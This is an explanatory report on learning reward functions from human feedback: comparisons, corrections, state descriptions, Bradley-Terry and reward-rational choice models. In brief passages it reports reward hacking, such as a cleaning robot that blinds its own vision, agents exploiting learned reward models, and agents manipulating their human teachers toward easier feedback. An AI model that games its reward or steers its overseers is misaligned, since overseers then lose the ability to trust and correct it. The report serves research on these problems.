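# Human Feedback to Reinforcement Learning Agents in Several Forms: Comparisons, Corrections and Descriptions of World States

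## How an agent learns what people want

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score that an engineer fixes in advance. People can express those judgements by choosing between two behaviours, correcting what the agent does, or describing the state of the world they want. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that choices between two behaviours, called pairwise preferences, have become so common that many people use "RLHF" to mean learning from them. But the forms carry different information, so an agent that accepts only one may miss some of what its user could have told it.

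### States, trajectories and rewards

An agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, and can learn to act better. Researchers usually describe its task mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of the agent's behaviour, and a policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions.

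The reward function gives each state and action a number for how good it is. Adding these numbers up along a trajectory τ gives its return, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define as

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s and a are the state and action at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Training means changing the policy so that the expected return goes up.

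Take a robot that has to cross a room containing a rug and a vase. It can follow path A, which takes 6 steps, 2 of them on the rug; path B, which takes 8 steps and touches nothing; or path C, which takes 8 steps, stays off the rug and breaks the vase. With γ set to 1, the return of a path is

−(steps) − g × (steps on the rug) − v × (1 if the vase breaks, otherwise 0)

The number g is the cost of a step on the rug, either 0 or 2, and v is the cost of a broken vase, either 0 or 10. That leaves four possible reward functions, which rank the paths differently:

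| Reward function | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0, v = 0 | −6 | −8 | −8 |
| g = 0, v = 10 | −6 | −8 | −18 |
| g = 2, v = 0 | −10 | −8 | −8 |
| g = 2, v = 10 | −10 | −8 | −18 |

The user cares about both the rug and the vase, so the bottom row is correct and path B is best. The robot does not know this and starts with a probability of 1/4 on each row.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

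An engineer who thought only about speed would set the reward to −1 per step. A robot that maximises this reward takes path A, straight over the rug, and the user gets −10 when −8 was available. The engineer can fix this particular mistake by adding a rug penalty, but has to think of the rug first.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument with a very similar scene, in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer can penalise that in advance, but a real building contains many other things the robot could damage (the paper mentions electrical sockets and the walls), and listing them all may not be feasible. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so the agent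 may do serious damage for a tiny gain on the task. The paper treats reward hacking as a separate failure, where the agent finds an easy way to satisfy the reward as written but not as intended, such as a cleaning robot that earns reward for finding no mess and disables its own vision.

For some tasks, nobody knows how to write even a first draft of a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how, although anyone watching can tell a good scrambled egg from a bad one. Even when success is easy to define, an agent may succeed too rarely to learn from it. Designers then add intermediate rewards for things that usually accompany success, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that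 agents often collect those rewards instead of doing the task.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a hand-written reward as evidence about what its author meant, alongside demonstrations, comparisons and everything else a person does around a robot. This seems right, and it also suggests a limit to learning the reward instead, since a learned reward is only as complete as the feedback behind it. If no feedback ever concerns the vase, the learned reward will omit it, just as the engineer's did. Kaufmann and colleagues report an ongoing dispute about how far RLHF solves the problem, since an agent may gain by steering its human teacher towards feedback that is easier to satisfy, or by exploiting errors in the teacher's judgement.

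### The training loop

RLHF runs as a cycle:

1. The agent acts under its current policy and produces trajectories.
2. A person gives feedback on some of them.
3. A learning algorithm fits a reward model to all the feedback so far. A reward model is a reward function learned from human feedback, in modern systems usually a neural network.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more of the reward that the model predicts. The new policy produces new trajectories, and the cycle starts again.

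In Christiano and colleagues' system, the person in step 2 watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, or marked them as equal or impossible to compare. The steps ran at the same time, so the agent never had to wait for an answer.

The reward model scores the agent in place of a person because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to score directly, let alone consistently. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task, and the model scored the rest.

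Repeating the cycle also matters because a reward model that has only seen early, clumsy behaviour can be badly wrong about what the agent does later, and an agent in training tends to find such errors. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. However, the training algorithm then has to cope with a reward that keeps changing.

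In one turn of the cycle, the robot might walk path A and then path B. If the user prefers B, the reward model comes to assign a penalty to steps on the rug, and training shifts the robot towards B. The user's feedback doesn't have to be a comparison, though. Step 3 needs some rule that connects the feedback to rewards, and people have devised such rules for many kinds of feedback.

### Feedback channels

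A feedback channel is a form in which a person can express a preference to an agent. Kaufmann and colleagues use "feedback type" for much the same thing and define it as a kind of interaction in which a human conveys some information about their preferences. Other researchers use "modality", which can be confusing because a "multimodal" language model is one that handles images or sound as well as text. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, instead call their teaching method multi-modal because it draws on demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops. The two senses are independent. A user who types "B was better" and a user who says it aloud are using the same channel through different media, and a single typed message can contain both a comparison and a correction. Metz and colleagues complain that the literature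 does not clearly define "multi-modal feedback" beyond the use of several methods at once.

This report focuses on three forms of feedback. A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better, such as "path B was better than path A". A correction is a change a person makes to what the agent is doing or has produced, as when the user pushes the robot off the rug halfway along path A. A state description specifies which states of the world a person wants or does not want, but not how to reach them, for example "the vase should be in one piece".

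People can also give feedback through demonstrations, in which they perform the task themselves, ratings, in which they score a single behaviour, and stop signals, which halt the agent. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of each. A demonstration constrains the reward only along the path the expert took. Ratings put behaviours in order but don't capture how strongly the person prefers one to another. A stop signal marks something as unacceptable but doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. Kaufmann and colleagues consider stop signals too sparse to learn a reward from on their own, and class them as a supplement to other feedback.

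### How channels differ

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 in which people gave feedback to artificial agents, and classified the feedback along nine dimensions. The first three concern the person, the next three the interface, and the last three the reward model.

| Dimension | What it asks | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What is the person trying to do? | Evaluate, instruct, describe, or nothing in particular |
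| Expression form | Does the person give the feedback deliberately and directly? | Explicit, implicit |
| Engagement | Who starts the exchange? | Proactive (the person), reactive (the system asks) |
| Target relation | Does the feedback set one behaviour against another? | Absolute, relative |
| Content level | What is the feedback about? | A particular instance, a feature, or the context of the feedback itself |
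| Target actuality | Has the person seen the behaviour? | Observed, hypothetical |
| Temporal granularity | How much behaviour does it cover? | A single state or action, a segment, an episode, all behaviour |
| Choice set size | How many answers can the person give? | Two, several, infinitely many |
| Exclusivity | Is this the only source of reward information? | Single, mixed |

The meaning of silence depends on the user's engagement. If the user is free to comment at any time and says nothing while the robot crosses the rug, the silence can count as mild approval, but not if the user speaks only when the robot asks. Feedback about the context carries no reward information itself but affects how to interpret other feedback. In an example from Metz and colleagues, a user tells a household robot that they have poor eyesight and may confuse small objects.

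People give some feedback unintentionally, such as through facial expressions and gaze. The state of a room can also reveal what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a robot that starts work in a room where a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of the floor. Someone has been moving around the room for a while, and a careless person would probably have broken the vase, so the robot can infer that the person cares about it.

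In this scheme, a comparison evaluates particular behaviour the person has watched relative to other behaviour, usually with two possible answers. A correction instructs the agent how to improve behaviour the person has watched. The person has to imagine something better, and when movements are continuous, there are infinitely many changes they could make. Descriptive feedback is about features, such as "on the rug" or "vase broken", and can apply to situations that have never come up. This lets a user rule out path C before the robot has gone near the vase.

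The scheme is weakest on descriptive feedback. Metz and colleagues concede that the literature defines this type poorly, and their own category includes remarks about how the robot moves as well as how things should end up. A state description covers only the latter. Researchers also disagree about how to classify corrections. Metz and colleagues call them relative. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose list of attributes builds on earlier work by Metz and others, count a correction as feedback on a single trajectory, but add that it could also be read as a comparison between the old trajectory and the improved one. The disagreement matters in practice because an algorithm has to use one reading or the other to learn from a correction.

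### Updating beliefs about the reward

An agent can treat any form of feedback as evidence about which reward function is right. Jeon and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. For each candidate reward function, the agent multiplies the candidate's probability before the feedback by the probability that the person would give that feedback if the candidate were right. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaled values are the posterior, which is the agent's probabilities for the candidates after it has seen the feedback.

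Before any feedback, the robot's expected return is −8 for path A, −8 for path B and −13 for path C, so it has reason to avoid C but no basis for choosing between A and B. The user then says that B is better than A. Suppose that users name the path they prefer nine times out of ten (this number usually comes from a formula for noisy human choice). The user's answer has a probability of 0.9 if g is 2, because the user then prefers B, and 0.1 if g is 0, because the answer is then a mistake. Multiplying by each reward function's starting probability of 1/4 gives 0.225 for each of the two with g = 2 and 0.025 for each of the two with g = 0. These four values add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the new probabilities, which are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05.

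The probability that the user minds the rug has gone from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected return of path A drops to −9.6, so the robot should take B. If the user gave the same answer again, and slips were independent, the 0.9 would rise to about 0.99. The probability that the user minds the vase is still 0.5 because neither path went near it, and more answers about A and B will not change that.

Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the candidates that the agent starts with. If the robot's designer had left v out of the reward function, the user's complaints about broken vases could not have taught the robot that vases matter. The problem that Amodei and colleagues raised for hand-written rewards therefore partly remains. The designer must still list what might matter, but the agent can learn how much each item does.

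Exact updating can be done by hand with four candidates, but a neural network has a continuum of possible settings, and Jeon and colleagues note that exact updating is then often intractable. Some methods approximate the posterior, as Baur and colleagues do by fitting a simpler probability distribution to it. Many others keep only the single reward function that best fits the feedback, which loses information the robot needs about what is uncertain. A single best-fitting model has to assign some value to the vase even if no one has ever given feedback about it, and nothing in the model marks that value as a guess. Christiano and colleagues partly addressed this by training several reward models on different samples of the same feedback and using their disagreement as a rough sign of uncertainty to decide what to ask next. They describe this as a crude approximation, and it made performance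 worse in some of their tasks.

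## Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon and colleagues proposed one rule, reward-rational choice, for connecting many kinds of feedback to rewards. The robot treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options and assumes that the person chose more or less in line with the reward they have in mind. Switching the robot off counts as a choice because the person could have let it carry on. Larian and colleagues still used this rule as their model of human feedback in 2026.

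### The formula

The option set, written C, contains the alternatives from which the robot assumes the person chose, whether or not anyone showed them to the person. The grounding ψ is the rule that maps each option to the trajectories it refers to. The robot needs it because a reward function scores trajectories, and a push or a sentence is not a trajectory. The rationality coefficient β is a number for how reliably the person picks the better option. If the person's reward function is r, the probability that they choose option c is

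P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r(ψ(c)) is the return of the trajectory that c refers to, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option refers to several trajectories, their average return takes the place of r(ψ(c)). Researchers call a person who chooses this way noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational.

The robot's update about the rug assumed that users name the path they prefer nine times out of ten, which corresponds to a β of about 1.1. A user who minds the rug gets −8 from path B and −10 from path A, so the probability of choosing B is exp(−8β) / (exp(−8β) + exp(−10β)), or 0.9. In this model, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. For a user who minds the vase, B and C differ by 10 points, and with the same β that user would pick C about once in 60,000 choices. That rate is implausibly low for a real person, who can press the wrong button however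 much is at stake.

With β at 0, the person chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. As β grows towards infinity, the person always picks the best option, and the feedback becomes a constraint on the reward function:

r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C

If the user prefers B to A, then −8 must be at least −6 − 2g, so g must be at least 1. This rules out both reward functions with g = 0. The constraint is easy to compute, but a single mistake by the user would permanently rule out the correct reward function.

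Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best option by an average amount ε. Many probability distributions fit that description. The formula above is the one with the highest entropy, so it assumes nothing else about the person. Each ε corresponds to one β. The user who picks the wrong path one time in ten, and loses 2 points each time, has an ε of 0.2. This derivation makes the formula a reasonable default when we know nothing else, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

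### Option sets and groundings

Jeon and colleagues fill in the formula for each channel as follows.

| Channel | Option set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The two trajectories that the person sees | Each trajectory refers to itself |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made to the robot's position at that moment | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position, with the same start and end |
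| Language | Every instruction that the robot considers relevant | All trajectories that fit the instruction, each equally likely |
| Stop signal | Switch the robot off, or do nothing | Off: the trajectory so far, after which the robot stays put. Nothing: the whole planned trajectory |
| Observed state of the world | Every state in which the robot might have found the world | Everything people could have done beforehand that ends in that state, each course of action equally likely |

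Only in a comparison does the person see the option set. For the other forms of feedback, the robot has to assume the set, and its assumption affects what it learns. The comparison between A and B left the probability that the user minds the vase at 0.5. If the set also contains C, choosing B raises that probability to 0.64, because the user did not choose a path that breaks the vase.

Jeon and colleagues had to adjust some earlier interpretations of feedback to unify them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the room as the robot finds it, whereas Jeon and colleagues average the rewards of those pasts before applying the exponential. Experiments have also found that people praise and punish relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore ground punishment to the trajectory the person expected, which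 treats "bad robot" as a preference for that trajectory rather than as a reward of −1. A designer can apply the same method to a new kind of feedback by working out what else the person could have done and which trajectories each option stands for.

### Combining several pieces of feedback

If the pieces of feedback are independent once we know the reward function, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities:

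P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ)

Each factor has its own option set, grounding and β, so the factors can come from different channels. Suppose the user says that B is better than A, and later pushes the robot from path C onto path B. The robot can read the push as a choice of B over C. A user who cares about the vase would almost certainly make that choice, while a user who doesn't would make it half the time, because to them the two paths are equally good. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling gives the correct reward function (g = 2, v = 10) a probability of 0.6, up from 0.45 after the comparison alone.

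The calculation assumes that someone who didn't care about the vase would push the robot half the time. This is doubtful, because that person would have no reason to get up and push it, so a real push is stronger evidence than 0.5 allows. The formula leaves out the person's effort. Jeon and colleagues note that one could add it, so that the person weighs the reward against the effort of giving the feedback, but the designer would then need to know how much effort each feedback channel takes.

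### Are people noisy maximisers?

The formula originally described choices between a few distinct items. Trajectories come in endless slight variations, and adding near copies of one trajectory increases the total probability the formula assigns to that set of similar trajectories. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction on 80 people recruited online. One group chose between two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5% of them went left. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right that closely resembled the original right-hand route. According to the formula, the share going left should have dropped to 23%, but 41% went left.

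A robot that relies on the formula would therefore underestimate the probability that someone goes left, and would infer too strong a preference from that choice. Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar ones surround it. Their version predicts 47.5%, which is compatible with the data. But the second group had only 37 people, so the experiment is better evidence against the standard formula than for this particular replacement.

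People also make systematic mistakes, such as looking only a few steps ahead or overestimating the chance that things will turn out well. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated robots that know which bias a person has with robots that assume noisy rationality. The wrong assumption hurt the robots' inferences far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes the person saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much.

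Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the robot's model of a person can ruin the reward it infers. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the robot's model but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot happened to record.

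Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model of it. A better model therefore lowers this bound. The result requires, roughly, that if an action becomes less appealing as some part of the reward grows, it never becomes more appealing as that part grows further. They give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, but in their experiments on small grids and a lunar landing game, including some with real human demonstrations, small modelling errors did not produce large reward errors. Both proofs concern demonstrations and assume that enough data would identify a unique reward. The second assumption is strong, since the robot in the vase example stays ignorant about the vase.

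### Setting β for each channel

β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same. A method that learns only from comparisons can set β to 1 and let the reward model find its own scale. With two channels this no longer works, because the ratio between their β values determines how much one counts against the other. A choice of B over A multiplies the odds that the user minds the rug by exp(2β), which is 9 when β is 1.1 and 729 when β is 3.3. If the robot uses 1.1 for comparisons and 3.3 for corrections, one mistaken correction cancels three correct comparisons.

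In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether estimating β separately for each feedback channel helps in learning rewards. Earlier methods usually set it to 1 or another fixed value for every channel. Their tasks took place on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, where the reward depended on which colours the agent crossed. They first told a real or simulated person what the reward was and asked for feedback based on it. Because they knew the right answers, they could find the β that best fitted the person's mistakes. They then used this β to infer a different reward from new feedback.

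With simulated people who were in fact noisily rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The probability of a person's mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a robot that assumes too high a β becomes confident in the wrong reward after a mistake. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best fits even when β is too low, though the robot is less sure of it than it could be.

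Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments. With both biases at once, the average regret (the share of achievable improvement over random behaviour that the robot missed) fell from 0.37 with the default β to 0.11 with the fitted one. A robot with a perfect model of the biases got 0.05. Fitting β made no difference when the simulated people were optimistic. An optimist has wrong beliefs about what will happen, and treating those beliefs as random noise doesn't correct them.

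The same study tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, with the agent moving six times a second and sliding on if the person didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw a count of the tiles each path crossed. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to perfect. The gain was clearest when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001).

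The study makes a good case against using one β for both demonstrations and comparisons. It doesn't establish how reliable either is in general, because it had only seven participants and the experimenters built the difference in difficulty into the interface. The practical obstacle is calibrating each β. Ghosal and colleagues had to ask people to pretend they wanted a given reward, which they acknowledge may be difficult elsewhere. Simulations avoid this problem because the experimenter picks the values, as Baur and colleagues do when they generate comparisons and demonstrations with separate β values.

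A single value per channel may still be too coarse. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the higher this estimate, the closer β moves to 0. They built training data from questions designed to trigger biases, with the biased answer winning three times out of four. Models trained with the adjusted β favoured biased answers significantly less often than models trained without it. The biased choices were simulated, however. β here also reflects the language model's estimate of bias rather than how noisy the person is, so the result depends on what that model classifies as a bias. Because this β never goes below 0, the method can ignore a biased answer but can't learn from the direction of the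 bias.

### Does the agent know the option set?

A well-chosen β doesn't help if the robot is wrong about what else the person could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and never notices a cheaper, bigger packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

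Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on grids with patches of lava, where a person demonstrates a path and the robot infers how bad lava and delay are. They varied how the robot's assumed option set related to the person's real one, and whether the best option was available to the person. The table shows the average return the robot lost compared with one that knew the right option set. A negative number means the mistaken robot did better.

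| Robot's assumed option set | Best option available to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the real one | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger than the real one | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger than the real one | No | 0.228 |
| Partly different | No | 2.059 |

In all five cases, the median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs often didn't change enough to affect its behaviour. The 2.059 comes from a minority of very bad outcomes, the worst of which was a loss of 24.7. The first two rows are symmetric because the experimenters drew the sets in such a way that every pair was as likely to occur with the roles of robot and person swapped, and gains and losses therefore cancelled.

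The bottom row is so bad because the user's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. Suppose a sofa hides path B from the user, who picks A over C to save the vase. The robot assumes that they chose between A and B, and wrongly concludes that they don't mind the rug, even though the user made no mistake. The probability it assigns to the correct reward function falls from 0.25 to 0.05. With the right option set, it would have risen to about 0.33.

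Freedman and colleagues suggest designers should err towards a large option set, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends underestimating the set instead. Its example is a novice who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup but can't keep the cup upright. If the robot assumes the novice could have done better, it concludes they wanted the cup to spill.

The two recommendations address different errors. A set that is too large is harmless, or even useful, if the person can reach the best option. It causes losses when the person can't, as with the novice in the fourth row of the table. In the sofa example, giving the robot all three paths as its option set also barely helps, and the correct reward function still ends up at about 0.05. It seems better to find out what the person can see and do than to apply either rule in every case. The robot can at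 least detect one kind of error, because feedback outside its assumed set proves that the set is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour.

Large option sets also cause a computational problem. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) argues that many versions of the formula, including the one for demonstrations, cannot be used directly because the denominator sums over a huge or infinite number of options. Researchers usually approximate the sum, for example with a sample of trajectories. The sample then stands in for the full option set, and Bobu and colleagues warn that how it is drawn can significantly change what the robot infers.

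Researchers disagree about the options even for a simple stop signal, so the same button press would teach each of their robots something different. Jeon and colleagues use two options, stopping the robot now or letting it continue. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the whole planned path and picks the best moment to stop, which gives one option per time step. Baur and colleagues drop the choice model for this signal and simulate a person who becomes more likely to press the button as the robot's mistakes add up.

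### Does the agent know what the person meant?

Groundings can also be wrong, especially for language, though the option set gives the robot some common sense. "Do not go into the water" is compatible with not moving at all, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula accounts for this automatically and is equivalent to a standard model of how listeners work out what speakers mean.

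The same reasoning can lead the robot to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the user can say "stay off the rug" or "don't break the vase", and chooses the first, taking it for granted that a robot won't smash things. Paths B and C both stay off the rug, so the robot treats them as equally likely meanings. It infers that a user who minded the vase would never risk C and would have mentioned the vase instead. With β at 1.1, the probability that the user minds the vase drops from 0.5 to about 0.01. If the robot grounds "stay off the rug" to path B alone, the probability stays at 0.5, as it should. Jeon and colleagues allow for groundings that don't treat all matching trajectories as equally likely, but the formula doesn't specify which one to use.

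### Are pieces of feedback independent?

The product rule treats every piece of feedback as independent evidence. Jeon and colleagues consider this natural when the robot decides which kind of feedback to ask for, since the person then thinks about only one kind at a time. The rule fails when the person can choose the kind of feedback, because that choice is also evidence about the reward.

The rule can also fail within a single channel. The user behind the sofa would pick A over C again the next day for the same reason. The robot would count this as a second confirmation that the user doesn't mind the rug, and lower its probability that the user does mind from 0.1 to about 0.01. More feedback reduces the effect of random slips, but it makes the robot more certain of any mistake caused by a wrong option set or grounding, because that mistake is the same every time.

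### Feedback about facts

All of these calculations treat only the reward function as unknown. But people often tell a robot about the world rather than about what they want. The user might say that the rug is wet today, or that the vase is plastic and won't break. These remarks change what the robot should expect to happen if it takes path A or path C, but the user's values stay the same.

A robot that must interpret every remark as a choice between trajectories could take "the rug is wet" to mean that the user dislikes steps on the rug, and keep avoiding it after it has dried. A designer could pair each candidate reward function with a possible description of the world, but the robot would then have to work out whether a remark is about the reward or the world. A push off the rug is also ambiguous, because the user may dislike footprints or may believe that the robot is about to slip. Jeon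 and colleagues claim that their account fits many types of feedback, but accept that it won't fit all of them.

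## Pairwise comparisons

A user who compares path A with path B only has to say which was better, not how much better it was or whether it was good enough.

A user who rates paths out of ten, rather than comparing them in pairs, has to decide what a seven means and keep to that meaning for every later path. Ranking three or more behaviours amounts to making several comparisons at once. Someone who ranks the paths B, A, C tells the robot that B beats A, B beats C and A beats C. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes other related forms of feedback, such as picking the best of many trajectories, or scaled comparisons, where the person also indicates how strong the preference is.

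### The Bradley-Terry model

For two trajectories with returns R₁ and R₂, the general choice formula becomes

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂))

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βR₁) gives

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

so only the difference between the returns matters. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

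To train a reward model on comparisons, researchers usually set β to 1 and minimise the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

The sum runs over all the pairs the person has judged. If they chose trajectory 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose trajectory 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are ½. If the reward model gave the person's answer a probability of 0.88, the loss for that pair is 0.13. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.12 it is 2.13. Each training step raises the predicted return of the chosen trajectory and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the probability the model had given the wrong answer, so pairs it already predicts well barely change it.

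Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to allow for careless mistakes. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability of any answer never falls below 5%.

### What one answer is worth

If β is 1 instead of 1.1, the answer that B is better than A raises the probability that the user minds the rug from 0.50 to 0.88. The probability that they mind the vase stays at 0.50, because v cancels out of R₁ − R₂.

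The answer to a pairwise comparison has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit of information on average, however long or complicated the trajectories are. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Noise in the answer reduces the information further. The expected information is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the reward function. For A against B, that is 1 − 0.53, or 0.47 bits, whereas the robot needs 2 bits to identify one of four equally likely reward functions.

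Some questions yield more information than others. Comparing A with C yields 0.55 bits, but comparing B with C yields only 0.31, because a user who doesn't mind the vase would answer at random. Bıyık considers it an important limitation that each comparison gives so little information, whereas a demonstration reveals a person's action at every time step. Bıyık's methods therefore pick the question with the highest expected information.

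### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues showed that this small amount of information could be enough to train deep neural networks. They took eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, hid the rewards from the agent, and used them only to measure its performance. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then typically took three to five seconds per comparison.

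Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per robotics task nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. Even if ties count as a third possible answer, 700 answers carry at most about 1,100 bits, or less than 140 bytes. But the results with human feedback on these tasks come from single runs, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight tasks.

Results on the Atari games, which used 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the real score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

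The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward function. The best known is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Others have since taught the same robot a double backflip. *Preference Transformer* (2023) needed 300 comparisons, and found that a reward based only on the current state failed because the reward must track how many rotations the robot has completed. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used 1,032 comparisons, which took 34 minutes to collect because users judged groups of clips and each judgement produced several pairs. Since these pairs are not independent decisions, the counts aren't directly comparable.

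Christiano and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from numerical scores. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better. A program supplied the true scores in this test, so the result concerns how easily the model learns from each form. The researchers also think people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring, based on their experience of collecting this feedback.

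### What do people compare?

The Bradley-Terry loss assumes, not quite correctly, that people judge a clip by the rewards that accumulate during it. Suppose the robot starts 8 steps from its goal along path B. In one clip it takes the first two steps of path B, and in another, two steps in the opposite direction. Each clip has a summed reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

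Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

where V is the best return that the agent could still get from a state. The clip on path B has a regret of −8 − (−2 − 6) = 0. The clip in the wrong direction has a regret of −8 − (−2 − 10) = 4, because the robot is now 10 steps from the goal. Putting minus the regret in place of the return in the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that the user prefers the first clip. For two complete paths with the same start, the two models agree, so the calculation for A and B stands.

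The models also differ in how they account for luck. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the summed reward is high, but the regret is still positive because buying the ticket was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how they are asked.

The researchers tested the two models on preferences from people recruited online, who learned to drive a delivery van across a grid. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars, with 50 gained for reaching the destination and 50 lost for hitting a sheep. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Given the true reward, which the researchers knew, the regret model predicted these preferences better, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. With few comparisons to learn from, the regret model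 also led to near-optimal driving more often. With many, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the summed-reward model needed an extra batch of comparisons collected to help it. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random.

This is good evidence that people take into account where a clip starts and ends, although neither model explains most of the variation in the answers. The participants had also learned the map and its rewards beforehand. People who don't know what good behaviour looks like in a task can't judge how far a clip fell short of it. Using V also takes more computation, because V depends on the reward function that the agent is trying to learn and has to change whenever the estimate of that function changes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) still describes summed reward as the dominant model.

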